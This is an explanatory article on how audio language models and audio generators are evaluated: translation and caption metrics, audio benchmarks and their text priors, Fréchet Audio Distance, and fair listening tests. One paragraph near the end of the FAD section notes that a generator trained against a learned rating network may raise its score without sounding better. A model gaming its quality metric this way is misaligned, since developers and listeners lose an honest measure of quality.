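"Did you switch off the oven?" is a good translation of the woman's question in the kitchen. If the reference is "Did you turn off the oven?", five of its six words and three of its five two-word sequences match. A simplified BLEU that uses only these two lengths gives √(5/6 · 3/5), or 0.71. "Did you turn on the oven?", which means the opposite, gets the same score. Full BLEU would give both sentences zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so researchers normally calculate it over a whole test set. COMET handles rewording better because it was trained on human ratings.

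Captions of the same sound vary even more. The caption "Beeping and music, with a woman shouting a question" has a word error rate of 91% when scored against the equally good "A woman calls out over a radio while an alarm beeps".

Good transcription also doesn't guarantee a good understanding of audio in general. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash has a word error rate of 1.3% on clean read English, against 3.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on MMAR's reasoning questions, Gemini scores 83.7% and Flash 74.0%.

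### MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro

Most broad tests of audio understanding use multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of having many right answers. Three of them are especially common:

| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,305 |
| Average recording | 10 seconds | 19 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Source of the audio | Existing datasets | Internet videos | Mostly newly collected recordings |
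| Main content | Speech, sounds and music, usually one at a time | Mixtures of all three, with questions from signal properties to cultural knowledge | 49 skills, including long recordings, direction and comparing several clips |

*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2026) uses questions meant to take several steps to answer. One asks whether the cloths someone is throwing get heavier or lighter, and another which raag (a melodic framework in Indian music) a piece uses. Some questions have up to ten answer options, and 625 have none. People scored 77.9% overall.

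These are some recent scores, in percent:

| Model | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 82.2 | 80.0 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 81.8 | 79.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 83.7 | – |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 80.4 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| WeMM-Video-35B | 78.0 | 73.6 | 70.6 |
| WeMM-Video-9B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.9 | 78.5 | – |

The figures come from the Qwen3.5-Omni report, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) and *WeMM-Video* (2026), so most of these models were tested by their own developers. Small differences mean little, because a score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

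Researchers also run the same tests in different ways. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) uses only the MMAU-Pro questions with recordings under a minute, which removes one of the test's main difficulties. The scoring method also affects results, because official scoring programs can reject a correct answer for being too wordy.

An overall score can hide a very weak area. On MMAU-Pro questions that compare several recordings, people scored 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.2%, slightly worse than guessing. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a newer model that reached 37.9%.

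### Answering without the audio

On these broad tests, too, a model can get part of its score from the written question alone. This share is called the text prior. For example, one MMAU question asks for the source of a "moo sound", so a model can answer "cow" without using the audio.

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the text prior for eight audio language models. The researchers asked each question with the recording and again with only the text. They left the audio out instead of playing silence, because silence can change a model's answers. They also tested the text-only language models that the eight are based on.

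The text-prior rate is

R = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio.

On MMAU, the average is 44.6 / 68.6, or 65%. Here are the averages for all three tests, using only the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro:

| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With audio | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Without audio | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Original text model | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
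| Text-prior rate | 65% | 60% | 72% |

The models therefore kept 60% to 72% of their scores without any audio. This is a serious problem for the tests, but these percentages also include lucky guesses. A model that scores 25% without audio and 50% with it keeps 50% of its score, even if the text contains no clues to the answers. Subtracting the chance score from both results gives a stricter measure. For MMAU, it is (44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25), or 45%. The same calculation gives 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro.

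Audio training seems to make some models better at guessing answers without the audio. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio, while the text model it was built from scored 45.5%. One possible reason is that its training included similar questions, from which it learned which answers are likely. But DeSTA2.5 scored 28.1% without audio, only slightly above chance.

### How much of the clip a model needs

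Foo and colleagues then looked at questions that a model answered correctly with the audio and wrongly without it. These made up 22% to 30% of the tests, averaged across the models. The researchers cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question again with one piece at a time.

The model needed the whole clip for only 3.0% to 4.2% of these questions, which it failed when given any single piece. On MMAU, that is 4.2% of 29.1%, or about 12 in every 1,000 questions. The tests therefore rarely require a model to connect distant parts of a recording.

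The exact percentage is probably too low, because a question counts as solvable from a piece if the model answers it correctly with any piece, even by luck. A model that guessed independently among four options for each of five pieces would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The model's answers to parts of the same clip aren't independent, so luck probably has a smaller effect, but the study doesn't measure it.

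The need for audio also depends on the kind of question:

| Questions | Whole clip | Half the clip | No audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, MMAU | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% |
| Sounds, MMAU | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% |
| Music, MMAU | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% |
| Speech, MMAU-Pro | 57.6% | 49.6% | 33.0% |
| Sounds, MMAU-Pro | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% |
| Open-ended, MMAU-Pro | 66.0% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

Half a music clip is almost as useful as a whole one, which makes sense if the question is about the genre or an instrument that plays throughout. The open-ended scores are slightly higher without audio. Foo and colleagues suggest that the audio can distract a model. The scoring may also contribute, because another language model grades these answers on relevance and clarity as well as correctness, so a fluent guess could earn some credit.

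### The small gap for sounds on MMAU-Pro

Giving models the audio raises their scores on MMAU-Pro's sound questions by only 2.9 points, from 41.6% to 44.5%. This seems to be partly because some questions don't require listening, and partly because the models can't extract what they need from the recordings.

Kumar and colleagues put random guessing at 28.3% for sound questions, so the models get about 13 points from the wording and their general knowledge. But people scored 78.2%, which suggests that the recordings contain much more information than the models use. (The two papers count the sound questions differently, and nobody tested people without the audio, so the comparison is rough.)

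The same eight models gained 25.6 points from the audio on MMAU's sound questions, so they can use sounds when the task is easier, such as recognising a dog rather than judging whether thrown cloths are getting heavier. The average may also hide changes in both directions, because adding audio can correct some answers and spoil others.

A test designer can avoid most of this leakage. On *AuDiR* (2026), where a model has to apply a rule to a quantity it hears, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 23.9% without audio, about the same as guessing. It scored 98.5% when the quantity was written into the question, so its difficulty was almost entirely in getting the quantity from the sound.

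### Fréchet Audio Distance

Generated sound needs other measures, because a good recording of rain doesn't have to match any particular real one. The most common measure for music, Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), compares a whole collection of generated clips with a collection of real ones:

1. An encoder turns every clip into a vector, called an embedding.
2. For each collection, a program calculates the mean of the vectors, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary.
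3. It treats each collection as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and measures the distance between the two.

With g for generated and r for real, the formula is

FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^(1/2)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. If the encoder described each clip with only one number, the formula would simplify to

FAD = (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)²,

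where σ is the standard deviation. The first part compares the typical clips, and the second compares the variety. A generator that produced one excellent waltz again and again would match the mean but be penalised for its lack of variety.

Changing the reference set changes the score. Suppose the encoder measures only brightness, and a generator's waltzes have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1:

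| Reference set | Mean | Standard deviation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestral waltzes | 5 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Solo piano waltzes | 3 | 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The same waltzes score four times worse against the second reference set. The encoder matters just as much. One that measures only brightness can't detect an out-of-tune singer, and one that measures only pitch can't detect hiss, so the two could rank the same generators in opposite orders. Scores from papers that use different encoders or reference sets therefore aren't comparable.

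FAD estimates are also usually too high when they are based on few clips, so a generator can look worse simply because its developers tested fewer clips. An alternative, Kernel Audio Distance, removes this bias and doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions, but its results still vary a lot with few clips.

FAD also doesn't measure whether each clip matches its prompt. If a system's clips for rain and waltz prompts were swapped, its FAD would stay the same. Developers therefore often add a CLAP score, which compares each clip with its prompt but doesn't measure sound quality.

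Modrzejewski and colleagues review the evidence on whether FAD matches listeners' judgments. The original study found that it matched ratings of distorted music better than older measures did. But in 2025, Huang and colleagues collected people's choices between pairs of generated pieces of music and found that FAD correlated only weakly with their preferences. A different distance, calculated with an encoder trained on music, came closer to the listeners' ranking of the systems. A low FAD is reasonable evidence that a collection resembles its reference set according to one encoder, but not that people will enjoy the music.

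Some newer measures are networks trained to predict human ratings directly. One group of these networks learned to use genre as a proxy for quality and overrated pop music. If developers also use such a network to train a generator, the network's score is no longer independent evidence of quality, because the generator may have learned to raise the score without sounding better to listeners.

### A good listening test

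Human listeners are still the best judges of generated sound, provided that the test is fair. A comparison of two music generators could work like this:

1. The researchers choose 50 prompts before they listen to any output. Each system generates one clip per prompt, and nobody replaces the bad ones.
2. They match the loudness of the clips, because people often prefer the louder of two. All listeners use similar headphones.
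3. They recruit 40 listeners who had no part in building either system, and record their musical training.
4. Each listener hears 20 pairs in random order, without knowing which system made which clip. Each system comes first equally often.
5. For each pair, the listener answers two separate questions: which clip sounds better, and which one fits the prompt better.
6. The researchers report the size of the preference with a margin of error that accounts for repeated answers from the same people and about the same prompts.

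This produces 800 votes on each question, 16 per prompt. If 55% favoured one system and all votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 58%. But 20 votes from one person provide less information than 20 votes from different people, so the true interval is wider and might include 50%.

A codec is meant to reproduce an original, so rating it requires a different method. In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate several versions against the original. These include a hidden copy of the original and some deliberately damaged versions. A listener who rates the hidden copy poorly probably isn't paying attention or can't hear the differences. A waltz generated from a text prompt has no original, so it is better to have listeners choose between two clips.

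### Testing a claim of general audio ability

Suppose a company says its assistant "understands any sound" and plays the kitchen recording as proof. The assistant correctly reports an alarm and translates the woman's question. This is only one example, and the assistant could easily have guessed the alarm from her question about the oven.

A better test would use 200 versions of the recording, made from separate tracks for the voices, the radio and the alarm. Half would contain the alarm, and the woman would say the same words equally often with and without it. The tester would then take six steps:

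1. **Remove the audio.** Ask each question in writing without the recording. If the assistant still says that an alarm is sounding, it is guessing. Refusals need separate counting. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech test, one text-only model scored 41.0%, while another scored near chance partly because it refused 53% of the questions. A low score from a model that refuses doesn't show that the questions are free of clues.

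2. **Swap the audio.** Keep the question and the woman's words, but replace the smoke alarm with a kitchen timer. Score the two versions as a pair, as in the music tests, so that always answering "smoke alarm" earns nothing.

3. **Cut the audio.** The alarm starts at second 6, so an assistant that reports it from the first five seconds has invented it. Seconds 6 to 9 should be enough to identify the alarm, but counting all its beeps requires everything from second 6 to the end.

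4. **Mix the sources.** Test the alarm alone, then add the radio and the voices at several levels. Because the tester made the mixture, the right answers are known. The tester should also ask the open question "What can you hear?", since a model that can identify a background sound often leaves it out of a description.

5. **Compare it with a cascade.** Give a strong language model a transcript, and then a transcript with tags for sounds and tone. The cascade has to be a good one. Kumar and colleagues' caption-based cascade with GPT-4o scored only 35.3% on MMAU-Pro, about the same as Foo and colleagues' models without any audio, so beating it proves little. On *ESCUCHA*, by contrast, a simple cascade with a 4-billion-parameter language model scored 60.0% and beat every audio model but one.

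6. **Report each kind of sound separately.** *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test with long recordings, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.3% overall and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 60.9%. On questions that depend on sound rather than meaning, Gemini scored 26.6% and Qwen 42.1%.

Invented results for the kitchen recordings could look like this. The question about the woman's words has four options and the others have two:

| Question | No audio | Transcript cascade | Tagged cascade | Assistant |
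|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the woman ask? | 26% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Is a smoke alarm sounding? | 50% | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| Does she sound worried or bored? | 50% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Is the song in a major or minor key? | 50% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

The company could truthfully advertise an average of 77%, but these results would not support a claim that the assistant understands all sounds, only that it understands speech and detects smoke alarms in kitchens. Its score for identifying the song's key is within about 7 points of guessing, which is the margin of error with 200 recordings, and it judges her tone no better than the tagged cascade does.
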